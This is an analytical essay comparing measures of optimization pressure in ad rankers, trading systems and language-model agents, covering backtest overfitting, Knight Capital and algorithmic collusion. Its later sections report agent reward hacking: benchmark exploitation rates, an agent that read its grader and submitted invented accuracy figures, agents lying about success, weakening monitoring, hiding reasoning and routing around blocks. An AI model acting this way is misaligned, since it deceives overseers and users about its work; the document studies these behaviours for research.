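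A backtest only estimates the true ratio. If a worthless rule has a true ratio of zero, its estimated annual ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√y, where y is the number of years of data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the highest estimate one should expect among N independent worthless rules, in units of that standard deviation:

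expected maximum ≈ (1 − γ) · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For N = 1,000, the formula gives 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38, or about 3.26. The exact figure is 3.24, the same as for the best of 1,000 language-model outputs with normally distributed scores. The KL divergence is also the same, 5.91 nats, if the base policy draws one rule at random from the source that supplied the 1,000 rules.

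With one year of data, the best of 1,000 worthless rules should therefore show a Sharpe ratio of about 3.3. With five years of data the ratio falls to 1.46, and with ten years to 1.03. Bailey and colleagues calculate that a researcher with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent versions of a rule. Beyond that, the best version will probably show a ratio of at least 1 even if every version is worthless. Even a simple rule can have more than 45 versions, since seven on-off settings produce 128.

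Selection still helps if some of the rules are good. Suppose true Sharpe ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and researchers backtest 1,000 rules on five years of data. On average, the winner will have a ratio of about 2.2 in the backtest and a true ratio of about 1.2. This gap is an example of regressional Goodhart. The rule with the best backtest is still the best choice, but anyone who borrows money to trade it because they believe its ratio is 2.2 is taking far more risk than they realize.

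### The deflated Sharpe ratio

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) turns this calculation into a test for a selected rule. The first step is to calculate the Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone, given the number of backtests and how much their results vary. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the rule's true Sharpe ratio is higher than this benchmark. The conventional pass mark is 0.95.

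The table shows the formula's results for a rule with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over five years of daily returns. The calculation assumes that returns are normally distributed and that the estimated ratios vary across trials only as much as those of worthless rules would.

| Independent backtests | Best ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Chance that the best of that many worthless rules reaches 2 |
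|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | above 0.9999 | 0.0004% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.004% |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.986 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.18 | 0.35 | 98% |

The test can be stricter than it looks. In the row for 1,000 backtests, the rule fails with 0.89, although 1,000 worthless rules would produce a ratio of 2 only about once in 250 searches. The rule easily passes the Šidák correction, an older and simpler method shown in the last column, because that method only requires evidence that the true ratio exceeds zero, while the deflated ratio requires evidence that it exceeds 1.46. Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* presents three more ways to discount a Sharpe ratio and notes that the user has to choose among them.

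A deflated ratio of 0.89 also doesn't mean that the rule has an 89% chance of being profitable. ADIA Lab's *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* lists this kind of confusion among five common errors. Another is assuming that returns are normally distributed. *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods* (López de Prado and Lewis, 2018) gives the full formula, which also corrects for lopsided returns and frequent extremes. If the daily returns of the rule in the table had a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, large losses would be more common than large gains, and both would be more common than under a normal distribution. The rule's deflated ratio after 1,000 backtests would then fall from 0.89 to 0.87.

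The number of backtests matters much more, and it is hard to establish. Many trials are slight variations on one another, so 1,000 backtests may contain far fewer than 1,000 independent chances to get lucky. In one example, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random prices and tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent trials, and 1.27 for about 100. A single random series can't settle the exact number, but the 8,800 versions were clearly equivalent to far fewer independent trials.

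López de Prado and Lewis estimate the effective number of trials by grouping trials whose returns move together and counting each group as one trial. They tested the method on simulated sets of 20 to 160 strategies with a known number of groups, and it usually found the right number. But the method needs the returns of every trial, including the failures.

Researchers often don't keep those records or don't disclose them, for reasons that López de Prado and Lewis say range from negligence to fraud. A researcher who ran 1,000 independent backtests but disclosed only 10 would report a deflated ratio of 0.998 for the rule in the table instead of 0.89. Holding back some data for a final test doesn't solve the problem if researchers keep testing new rules on it.

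Bailey and colleagues compare hidden trials to an old swindle. A forecaster emails a large number of people, telling half that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. The forecaster then drops everyone who got the wrong prediction and repeats the process with the rest. After ten months, one in 1,024 of the original recipients has seen ten correct predictions in a row. This record comes entirely from selecting recipients, though it looks like 10 bits of forecasting skill. A best-of-n equivalent for a trading rule is therefore easy to calculate for a firm with good records of its trials, and nearly impossible for an outside investor who can't see them.

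### From backtest to real profit

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 strategies that users had written on Quantopian, a website for developing and testing trading algorithms. Each strategy had at least six months of later results. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the larger the gap between its backtest and its later results, as one would expect from selection.

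Six months is a short time, so even the true Sharpe ratios would have predicted those results poorly. If true annual ratios vary with a standard deviation of 0.7, knowing them would explain only about 20% of the variation in six-month results, and an unselected five-year backtest would explain about 14%. The measured figure is well below that, so noise in the later results probably isn't the only reason it is low. Volatility and the largest past loss were better predictors than the Sharpe ratio. A machine-learning model that used many features of the backtests explained 17% of the variation in the results of strategies it had not seen.

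More optimization can even reduce later profit. Bailey and colleagues divided random price paths into two halves and selected the path with the best Sharpe ratio in the first half. The selected paths' ratios averaged about 1.7 in the first half and about zero in the second, so selection neither helped nor hurt later performance. They then changed the simulation so that a path's cumulative performance tended to drift back towards a long-run level, losing half of any excess in 138 steps. With this change, the paths that did best in the first half tended to do worst in the second. This is overoptimization, but the researchers built the reversal into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence of how often real markets behave this way.

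Real trading rules can also lose their profit because other people start using them. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff used the dates of academic papers to separate this effect from statistical error. They studied 97 variables that researchers found to predict differences in returns between stocks. For each variable, they compared a portfolio's returns during the original study's sample, between the end of that sample and publication, and after publication.

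| Period | Return, if the original study found 1% a month |
|---|---|
| Original sample | 1.00% |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.74% |
| After publication | 0.42% |

Selection and luck account for at most the 26% drop before publication, because some of that drop may come from investors who learned of the finding early and traded on it. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who read the papers. As McLean explained to Fortune (2012), these investors' trading moves prices closer to what the companies are worth, which makes the strategy less profitable.

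Other evidence fits this account. After publication, the portfolios became more correlated with one another, as one would expect if the same investors had begun to trade on several published findings. Returns were also higher for portfolios concentrated in stocks that are risky or hard to trade, where rivals find it harder to compete the profit away. Returns fell most for the variables with the best original results, but this is weaker evidence because luck would produce the same pattern.

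Competitors therefore change how well the proxy works. After a rule is published, its backtest score on the original years stays the same but predicts future profit less well. The score falls once researchers add the later years to the backtest. None of the four candidate measures would reflect this change. For example, choosing the best of 1,000 rules applies the same 5.91 nats whether or not competitors have found the same rule.

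### What to compare a live system with

A live trading system has no natural base policy comparable to a language model from before reinforcement learning or an ad platform that shows random eligible ads. Doing nothing is one possibility, but a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, can't do nothing and stay in business. Last year's system is another, but as with ad rankers, comparing against last year's version measures only the latest improvement.

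For decisions about what to own, a passive portfolio such as an index fund can serve as the baseline. Comparing the system with it shows how much money the system's decisions added. But the baseline is then a single portfolio rather than a distribution, so if the system beats it, the baseline's probability of doing as well is zero and the bits of selection are infinite. Using random portfolios within the same risk limits avoids that problem.

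Suppose a system must bet the same amount on each of 500 stocks, either that it will rise or that it will fall. The baseline flips a coin for every stock. If the system always bets in the direction of its forecast, it needs only 500 comparisons to pick the best of 2⁵⁰⁰ portfolios according to its own predictions, which is 500 bits of selection.

Suppose the forecasts are right 50.2% of the time, and all price moves are independent and of equal size. The system would have an excellent annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.4. On any one day, though, coin flips would earn at least its average profit 46% of the time, which is 1.1 bits, compared with 1 bit for a median result. The same orders score 500 bits by the proxy. Forecasts in finance are so weak that even very strong optimization pressure on them has little effect on a single day's profit.

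A simple execution schedule can serve as the baseline for decisions about how to carry out a trade. For example, a schedule for buying 390,000 shares over a 390-minute trading day could be to buy 1,000 every minute. A system that gets a better average price than 99% of random schedules for the same purchase scores 6.6 bits.

That calculation assumes that the other schedules would have faced the same prices, but large orders move prices. López de Prado and Lewis observe that finance researchers cannot rerun a day in a laboratory without one participant's trades. A firm can instead assign some orders at random to the simple schedule and the rest to its trading system, much as an ad platform withholds ads from some users. This gives a sound estimate of the average saving, but not of how unlikely any particular result was.

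### Learning traders that collude

Trading systems that learn can also affect one another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) models a market in which reinforcement-learning algorithms replace the informed investors. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the algorithms as Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. The market follows a standard design in which a price-setter sees only the total of all orders. Informed traders have a reason to keep their orders small, because large orders reveal what they know.

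The algorithms learned to earn more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $1 more than its price, and every share they buy raises the price by a fixed amount. If they compete, their orders close two thirds of the gap. If together they buy only as much as a single trader would, they close only half, and each earns 12.5% more. Prices then contain less information for everyone else.

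Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms that sustain this restraint. In one, the algorithms respond to a price movement that suggests aggressive trading by trading aggressively themselves, which makes abandoning restraint unprofitable. In the other, the algorithms share a learning bias. If an aggressive order loses money early on through bad luck, the algorithm rates that action poorly and may rarely try it again. If all the algorithms learn this way, they all become cautious.

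Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which usually implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing. The objection is fair and matters in law, but it doesn't change the simulated result that profits are higher and prices less informative. It is less certain that real markets behave this way, because they contain many more kinds of trader and firms revise their systems when profits change.

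In these simulations, the proxy is profit, which is also what the owners want, and the algorithms earn it. The harm falls on other people in the market and arises from the way the algorithms interact. Each algorithm is simple enough that its own optimization pressure would look modest on any of the four measures, so measuring each system separately and adding up the results would miss this harm.

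In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI trading models could facilitate collusion without their managers intending or knowing about it. The committee also warned that models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. It described these as possible risks from more advanced systems, so the warning is not evidence that deployed systems already do this.

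### Compute at trading firms

Trading firms now own computing clusters comparable to those of some AI developers. XTX Markets, which forecasts prices for more than 53,000 financial instruments, reports that it trades $250 billion a day and has more than 25,000 graphics processors (GPUs) in its research cluster. If each GPU performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and the firm used 35% of that capacity, the cluster could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

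According to McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, Jane Street says it has tens of thousands of high-end GPUs, and news reports put its contracts with two cloud companies at a combined $19 billion. Quadrature, a smaller firm, lists 2,000 GPUs. Jane Street aims to increase its computing power tenfold, according to 杨's Chinese news report, *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*.

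These figures measure computing capacity, mostly for research. They don't measure how many rules the firms tested or how much computing went into each order. Each order may use little computing where speed is essential. McMurray notes that high-frequency traders have long used specialized chips to react as quickly as possible, which leaves little time for search.

More compute lets firms test more candidate rules. The head of research and development at Hudson River Trading, another large firm, expects that extra capacity will let researchers try more ideas and find more valuable strategies, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave(CRWV.US)再获金融巨头订单* (2026). But simply trying more rules brings limited gains. In the earlier example with some good rules, going from 1,000 backtests to 10,000 raises the winner's backtested ratio from 2.2 to 2.6 and its true ratio from 1.2 to 1.4. Firms that use the compute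 to improve their forecasts may gain much more, but their published hardware figures don't show how much compute goes to each use.

### Knight Capital

One of the best-known trading disasters involved almost no optimization. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a large American broker, was processing 212 small orders from its customers. The company had left an unused function in the software that sent orders to exchanges, and a faulty update activated it. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the software could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. It sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 19,000 for each customer order.

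According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others by the time it stopped the software. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

The faulty function wasn't searching for profitable trades or ranking alternatives. Random trading within Knight's normal limits would almost always have produced a better financial result, so the function scores close to zero bits of selection when outcomes are ranked by profit. Its KL divergence from the router's normal behaviour would be very large, even though optimizing a proxy didn't cause the change.

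Catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' model depends on competence, but Knight's loss required none, because exchanges accepted the router's orders automatically and the company's money backed them. A limit on the number of orders or the size of positions would have contained the loss, whether it came from a bug or a powerful optimizer. The SEC charged Knight with violating a rule that requires brokers to have such controls.

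## Language-model agents in use

A language-model agent in late 2026 often combines strong optimization pressure with wide reach, because its developers have trained it to score well and its users have given it access to files, programs and accounts. Knight Capital's router, by contrast, could do great damage but wasn't pursuing a proxy. Much of the pressure in a language-model agent arises while it works on a task, which makes that pressure hard to measure.

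### From training to the finished task

Developers train agents with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as fixing software until the unit tests pass. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at each task, compares each attempt's score with the group's average, and makes the above-average attempts more likely.

Training that reinforces the attempts scoring above their group's average can teach an agent to cheat on hard tasks. Suppose a model never solves a task honestly but passes the tests by cheating on 1% of attempts. More than a quarter of 32-attempt groups would contain at least one cheat. In those groups, only the cheating attempts score above average, so training reinforces only cheating. If the model also solved the task honestly on 30% of attempts, about 97% of the passing attempts would be honest.

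Developers add optimization pressure after training when they revise the prompts and tools, and users add more when they keep the best of several runs. A long run also lets an agent learn from its own attempts. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to edit a program, have an evaluator score it, record the result and edit it again until time ran out. Each attempt could use what earlier ones had revealed, so the attempts were not independent.

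When many agents work together, they can share this information. The systems Akhbari describes can add or remove agents during a run, split a search into branches and keep the best branch. Some also carry results from one run into the next, so counting only the attempts in the latest run leaves out the earlier search that produced those results.

### Training without a KL penalty

KL divergence is the obvious measure of optimization pressure in training, since developers can compare the trained model with the one from before reinforcement learning. But published KL values for recent reasoning models are scarce, as are figures for reinforcement learning's share of training compute. The account of training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning but gives neither figure.

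Some developers have also dropped the KL penalty. The GRPO objective used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 includes one. Dymetman, however, cites research from 2025 that calls it unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the penalty on tasks with checkable answers but omits it from its main experiments on other tasks. Without the penalty, the training objective no longer favours the policy closest to the base policy among those that always pass.

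Developers who apply the KL penalty have to estimate KL throughout training. Those who drop the penalty no longer need the estimate, though they can still make one afterwards by sampling from the trained model. Outsiders usually can't calculate KL, because they would need the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the same text.

Outsiders can use pass rates to calculate a minimum for the KL divergence of the trained agent from the original. If training raises the pass rate on a task from 10% to 80%, the KL between the two pass/fail distributions is about 1.4 nats, and the KL over the full text can't be lower. It could be much higher, because training may also have changed the agent's style or its choice of method.

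Even a KL penalty may do little to prevent cheating. Suppose the base model takes a certain shortcut on 1% of tasks, and training makes the model take it every time without changing anything else about those runs. The KL is then only 4.6 nats for the whole run, or less than 0.0005 nats per token over 10,000 tokens.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Its agents proved that the equations of fluid motion can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

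If we treat the run as 10,000 independent attempts, the best-of-n formula gives a KL of 8.2 nats, or about 12 bits. The average number of bits of selection is slightly higher, about 14. Choosing one ad from ten million can count as up to 23.3 bits, so this measure could assign more optimization to choosing an ad than to solving Navier–Stokes.

The problem is even clearer in a smaller OpenAI run. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Counted as independent attempts, the agents' work would amount to only about 5 bits of optimization pressure.

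Independent attempts would be enough only if each agent had a high enough chance of finding the proof. If that chance were one in 10,000, at least one of 10,000 agents would find it 63% of the time, but if it were one in a billion, a group of that size would succeed only about once in 100,000 runs. OpenAI does not give a success rate for single agents.

The agents were also far from independent. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. OpenAI encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then used its Codex software to collect each group's most useful insights and add them to new prompts. The group that found the proof received prompts of this kind. OpenAI also gave the agents the Euler solution and switched them to a newer version of the model partway through.

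Feedback and sharing can make a search much faster. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a guess at each step has a one-in-1,000 chance of being right. A complete blind attempt succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶⁰, so finding the proof counts as about 200 bits of selection. If a checker confirms each correct step, finding the proof takes about 20,000 guesses on average. If 10,000 agents share every confirmed step, they will probably finish in 20 rounds of one guess each. By comparison, keeping the best of 20,000 independent complete attempts would give only 13 bits of KL divergence.

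The checker must be reliable, though. If it also approves 1% of wrong steps, only about one approved step in 11 is right, and a chain of 20 approved steps will almost certainly contain an error.

OpenAI doesn't explain how the agents checked intermediate steps, although they could run code. Once they had a proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This made the proxy almost identical to the true objective, because Lean accepts only proofs that establish the stated theorem, though someone still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one. When the proxy and the objective match this closely, even very strong optimization pressure can do little harm.

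The agents also benefited from outside information. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. It tried all the open problems, then moved agents to Navier–Stokes after seeing the Euler result. Choosing one problem from a short list provides only a few bits, but a hint about the method could provide many more. For example, a hint that raises the chance of success from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ provides 30 bits, more than twice the 12 bits from counting agents.

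People disagree about how much outside information OpenAI had. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the Euler equations with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies seeing their work before its release, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

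### What a better account would record

Akhbari lists the features that distinguish multi-agent systems from one another, including their starting information, communication, shared memory, control, budget and evaluator. One would need to know these features of the Navier–Stokes run to estimate its optimization pressure.

| Feature | What OpenAI reports | What one would still need |
|---|---|---|
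| Starting point | An unreleased model, several versions of the problem and later the Euler solution | The success rate of one agent with the same information |
| Communication | 2.7 million messages, and insights shared between groups | Which messages improved the search, and by how much |
| Checks during the search | Agents could run code | How often agents checked a step, and how often the checks were wrong |
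| Human control | Staff moved agents between problems and rewrote prompts | The alternatives that staff considered and rejected |
| Budget | 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens | The model's size and the amount of text the agents read |
| Final evaluator | A check in Lean | Confirmation that the formal theorem matches the original problem |

The budget is the easiest part to estimate. If the model had 100 billion active parameters, writing 130 billion tokens would take about 2.6 × 10²² operations, and reading files and messages would add to that. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

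The most useful missing figure is the agents' success rate without communication. OpenAI could estimate it on easier problems by running the same number of agents for the same time, with and without communication. The difference in success rates would show how much communication helped on those problems, though the effect might not be the same on a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes.

### How often agents exploit the score

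Most agents work on tasks whose checks are easier to game than Lean. Prasad and colleagues built three data-modelling tasks, each with a shortcut that raises the score on a public test but fails on new data. In one task, each record comes from a source, such as a user or device, and the same sources appear in the training and test data. An agent can score well by looking up each source's average result, but that doesn't help with new sources. Two AI judges found that 57.1% of final solutions across seven agents exploited a shortcut.

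In half the runs, the agents were told only to get a high score. Looking up a source's average is a sensible method if the same sources will appear again, so some of those agents may have misunderstood the goal. Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation in the other half, where the instructions warned against this kind of shortcut. The exploitation rate there was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Six of the seven agents showed that they recognized the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges flagged.

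Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that had honest solutions, such as searching logs and preparing data, and found reward hacking rates from 0% to 13.9%. Because each model was tested on only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, a model with a measured rate of zero could have a true rate of almost 4%.

The coding company Cursor audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution rather than working one out. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary, reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes tests on impossible tasks. The table gives rates from all four sources and, where the testers measured it, shows the effect of telling agents not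 to cheat.

| Task | Model | Exploitation rate | Rate when told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAITBENCH data modelling | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| BAITBENCH data modelling | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| BAITBENCH data modelling | Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| BAITBENCH data modelling | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| BAITBENCH data modelling | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
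| BAITBENCH data modelling | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| BAITBENCH data modelling | Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | – |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | – |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | – |
| SWE-bench Pro, successful attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 63% | – |
| Impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
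| Impossible coding tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Rates from different tests aren't comparable. Agents can't pass an impossible task honestly, and Cursor's figure counts only successes. Thaman's monitor flags any agent that reads the grader's private files, even if its answer is correct. Prasad and colleagues allow agents to read test answers as long as the final solution doesn't depend on them. Kimi's low rate is misleading because the model logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. It exploited the shortcut in 46.8% of the runs where it did log experiments.

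METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, found that cheating can make capability hard to measure. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though its post doesn't give the rate. METR estimates Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. It considers none of these figures robust.

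Exploitation also occurs in ordinary use. Rogero cites a study in which the research organization Transluce examined real coding sessions and found agents that lied about their success or weakened monitoring. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases.

### Does more pressure mean more exploitation?

Of the models in these tests, Thaman's two DeepSeek models come closest to allowing a comparison of different optimization pressures. They share an architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained mainly to imitate examples. R1-Zero exploited the score about 23 times as often. Yet if we record only whether each run contained an exploit, R1-Zero's KL divergence from V3 is about 0.3 nats. Thaman notes that the models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the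 whole difference.

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero reports that they generally cheated more in two sets of tests, with one model family as an exception in each, and cheated less in a third. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover more than score exploitation, but the drop is evidence that newer models don't always behave worse.

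How often agents use exploits also depends on how hard the task is to do honestly. In Prasad and colleagues' tests, the exploitation rate fell from 70.7% with 100 records to 47.9% with 100,000. They think larger datasets make it easier to find a real pattern. Thaman found that models that used almost no exploits on standard tasks used them more often on harder versions.

Removing opportunities to cheat can greatly reduce cheating. Thaman made the test environment harder to exploit, which reduced exploitation by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% of the original rate, without lowering task success. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that in other tests, blocking access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' scores by about 15%. Some of their earlier success had come from looking up answers.

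### When an agent can study its evaluator

Best-of-n can exploit a flaw at most n times as often as the base policy does, so one can estimate the danger from n and that base frequency. But an agent that can read the checking code may find the flaw on its first attempt. In one of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a prediction model. Instead, the agent read the program that checked submissions, inferred that it never loaded the model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file. The submission passed the visible check.

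None of the four measures would reveal that the agent invented its report. The agent made one submission and needed little compute. The KL divergence could be small if the base policy sometimes cheated in the same way. The bits of selection would be the same as for an honest report with the same score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that the smooth curves in their experiments could break down in this way. A test at lower pressure wouldn't reveal this, because the pressure may have changed less than the agent's ability to find flaws.

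OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how a system will grade, reward or monitor it. It uses "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the evaluation. In one OpenAI example, a model decides what to report about a survey by working out which answer will earn the highest reward. Counting such cases can miss models that don't write this reasoning down.

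Training may strengthen this tendency. Rogero describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. When human instructions conflicted with what the grading algorithm rewarded, the model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed.

A falling rate of detected exploitation could mean that models exploit less or that they hide it better. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

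Agents also tried to understand their evaluator in a test that was not designed to study this behavior. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

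### Ordinary proxy optimization or a different kind of failure

One view is that all these cases are ordinary proxy optimization. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as the difference between an output's true value and its proxy score. They describe flattery, fabricated reasoning and tampering with an evaluator as ways to exploit this gap.

Systems with no understanding of an evaluator can fail in similar ways. Rogero describes models that learned to diagnose pneumonia partly by recognizing scans from hospitals where the disease was common, and that did much worse on unfamiliar scans. A standard statistical model could likewise exploit the repeated sources in Prasad and colleagues' task. If agents are just another case of this problem, developers can respond by improving the proxy or applying less pressure.

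Wang and colleagues also argue that agents are different, because models able to reason about their own evaluation create qualitatively new risks. Such a model can learn a general strategy of exploiting evaluators and apply it to other tasks. A pneumonia classifier that relies on the wrong feature of a scan doesn't develop other harmful behaviour as a result, but Rogero cites Anthropic's finding that learning to exploit rewards greatly increased other bad behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research.

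Agents can also look for a new exploit when developers remove an old one. According to Rogero, when the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried other commands to get around the block. Fixing one flaw in a proxy may therefore reduce exploitation less than one would expect from how often agents had exploited that flaw.

"Proxy optimization" seems an accurate description of these cases, since the score rises without the result people wanted. But the same measurements may not predict the harm. The risk with best-of-n depends on how often the base policy happens to exploit a flaw, while the risk with an agent also depends on whether it can discover the flaw by investigating.

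Thaman reduced exploitation by removing a shortcut, but this doesn't show which view is right, because both predict that reduction. A better experiment would leave the flaw in place and vary only whether agents could read the checking code, holding attempts and compute fixed. If exploitation were much more common when agents could read the code, attempts and compute would not be enough to predict how much optimization pressure the proxy could withstand.

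## The three systems side by side

The table collects figures for the three systems on all four candidate measures. Where a system has no figure, the cell gives the reason.

| Measure | Ad ranker | Trading system | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of selection | At most 23.3 for one ad, against a random pick from ten million | 10.8 on average for keeping the best of 1,000 backtested rules | About 14 for the Navier–Stokes run, if its 10,000 agents had worked independently |
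| KL divergence | 5 millionths of a nat against last year's ranker, counting only conversions. Against random ads, the figure depends only on how many ads there are | 5.91 nats for the choice of rule. None for an order, because live trading has no natural base policy | 8.2 nats for the Navier–Stokes run, on the same assumption. None for training, because developers rarely publish it |
| Best-of-n equivalent | 1.03 attempts by last year's ranker | 1,000, or far fewer if the rules resemble one another | Below 256 on average for older reasoning models on test problems. None for Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI gives no success rate for a single agent |
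| Search compute | Roughly 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per request at most, if one processor does the work | None for an order, because firms publish only the size of their clusters | About 2.6 × 10²² operations to write the text of the Navier–Stokes run, if the model has 100 billion active parameters |

Which system is under the most pressure depends on the measure. The ad ranker has the most bits of selection, the agents have the highest KL divergence, and the trading firm has the largest best-of-n equivalent. The agents' run used about 700 million times as many operations as one ad request, but it lasted 88 hours, while the request takes a tenth of a second.

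Some cells also have much better evidence than others. The figure of 1.03 comes from a 3% rise in conversions that Meta measured, and the figure of 256 comes from success rates that Yue, Chen and colleagues measured. The 1,000 backtests are only an example, since trading firms don't publish how many rules they try. The figures of 14 bits and 8.2 nats are based on a real number of agents but leave out the effect of the 2.7 million messages they sent one another. Even within a row, the cells describe very different decisions, such as choosing one ad, choosing a trading rule that may be used for a year, and proving a theorem.

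### How the order reverses

One possible way to fix the table is to give every system the same kind of baseline and the same definition of success. Suppose an ad ranker gets 103 conversions from 10,000 page views, and a coding agent passes the tests on 75% of its tasks. The next table shows the logarithm of each system's success rate divided by its baseline's success rate.

| Baseline | Ad ranker, in bits | Coding agent, in bits |
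|---|---|---|
| Random choice: a random ad (1 conversion) or random characters | 6.7 | Thousands |
| A simple system: the most popular ad (10 conversions) or the model before reinforcement learning (25% of tasks) | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Last year's version (100 conversions or 60% of tasks) | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The agent leads in the top and bottom rows and the ranker leads in the middle row, although neither system has changed. The two baselines in each row are also only loosely equivalent. An engineer could start from either the most popular ad or the untrained agent, but no principle makes them equivalent. Someone could just as well pair the model before reinforcement learning with a random ad, because both come before any optimization of the proxy. The ranker would then lead by 6.7 bits to 1.6.

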